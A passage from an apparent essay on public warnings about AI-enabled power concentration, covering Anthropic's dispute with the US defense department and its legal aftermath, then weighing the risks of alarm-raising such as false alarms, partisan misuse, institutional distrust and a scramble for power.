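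Anthropic lost the contract that Friday. Hours later OpenAI announced its own deal, with limits similar to Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on Saturday from the day before. The percentage alone doesn't show how many people left, and if few people uninstall the app on a normal day, even a large rise may involve only a small share of users.

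Without a stated limit, the public might have seen only a change in the wording of a contract. Instead, customers had a refusal, a deadline and a rival's deal to react to, all within about a day. But nobody had visibly crossed either limit. People could see only that the government had punished a company for insisting on its limits, while both the department and OpenAI claimed to respect similar ones. The public also learned of the dispute only because the company refused the government's terms and said so.

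Anthropic's refusal also had legal consequences. In March the government designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws. A California court rejected one designation in August as unconstitutional retaliation for speaking out, but in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the order (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). Anthropic has challenged that ruling. If the ruling stands, other companies may hesitate to set limits that could bring them the same designation.

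### The costs of raising the alarm

#### False alarms

Abels and colleagues recommend calling out every violation because nobody can predict which one will be decisive. Doing so could wear out people's attention. Suppose 5 of 100 government measures are dangerous, and a watchdog warns about 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. It would give four justified warnings and nine or ten unjustified ones, so only about 30% of its warnings would be justified. A more selective watchdog that warned about 60% of the dangerous measures and 1% of the harmless ones would raise that share to about 76%, but it would miss two dangerous measures instead of one.

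The evidence on fatigue is indirect. Abels and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Americans' anger at norm violations by the other party's politicians decreased over time. They also cite research in which safe experiences made warnings less effective. Neither finding measures how people respond after a watchdog has been wrong, because the study concerned real violations and the other research concerned a lack of bad outcomes. A watchdog could limit the risk of fatigue by recording every violation but calling for protest only when someone crosses an agreed line.

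#### Partisan use

Politicians can also use warnings about democracy to excuse their own abuses. In *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, Braley, Lenz and Adjodah surveyed 1,973 people and found that the more American partisans thought the other side would subvert democratic norms, the more willing they were to do so themselves. In two experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 people, they told partisans that their opponents were more committed to democratic norms than those partisans had believed. Participants then became more committed to the norms themselves and less willing to vote for candidates who broke them.

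*Why citizens vote away the democracies they claim to cherish* (MindBlog, 2023) reports the researchers' conclusion that aspiring autocrats may start democratic backsliding by accusing their opponents of it. This is a reasonable inference, but the experiments corrected people's fears and did not test what happens when a politician inflames them. The findings also raise a problem for honest campaigners, since a true warning that one party plans to misuse AI could make the other party's voters more tolerant of abuses by their own side.

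Warnings from outside can backfire too. Abels and colleagues describe how the European Union put pressure on Austria in the early 2000s, and later on Hungary, but support for both governments rose over time. Researchers they cite attribute this to leaders who presented the pressure as an illegitimate foreign attack. Limits that rival parties endorse before anyone breaks them should be harder to dismiss in this way.

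#### Distrust of everyone

Repeated warnings about captured institutions might teach people to distrust the courts and newspapers they would need in a crisis. The Hungarian experiment is slightly reassuring, because the lessons made people angrier at the government without making them less positive about civil society groups. But it didn't measure trust in courts, election officials or the press. It also didn't test reactions to harmless statements, so it can't show whether the lessons made people more cynical in general.

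Campaigners can reduce the risk by naming the act, the person responsible and the institutions that resisted. If people hear that "the minister ignored the court's ruling", they have a reason to support the court, but hearing that "the system is rigged" gives them a reason not to act.

#### A scramble for power

Hadshar warns in her 80,000 Hours profile that publicity could also give ambitious people ideas, lead those who expect to gain from concentrated power to organise against safeguards, or set off a scramble to seize power first. She therefore thinks most people should, for now, keep the danger in mind instead of working on it directly.

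She presents this as a reasoned concern and cites no case in which it happened. The nearest evidence comes from Braley and colleagues, whose results are consistent with the idea that fear of the other side makes people more willing to break rules. But they studied how ordinary voters answered questions. A head of government or AI executive has far more to gain from moving first, and more to lose if the attempt fails.

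Hadshar suggests using less adversarial language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs", and prioritizing work that would be hard to misuse, such as audits and transparency, over detailed descriptions of how someone could take control. Milder language may alarm rivals less, but it could also make a limit vaguer and harder for the public to rally around. A list of forbidden acts can avoid much of this conflict by describing each act precisely without accusing anyone of planning it.

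The limits would also have to bind everyone, including the officials who oversee AI companies. If an executive can verify that the government and rival companies accept the same audits, she has less reason to fear that waiting will leave her at their mercy.
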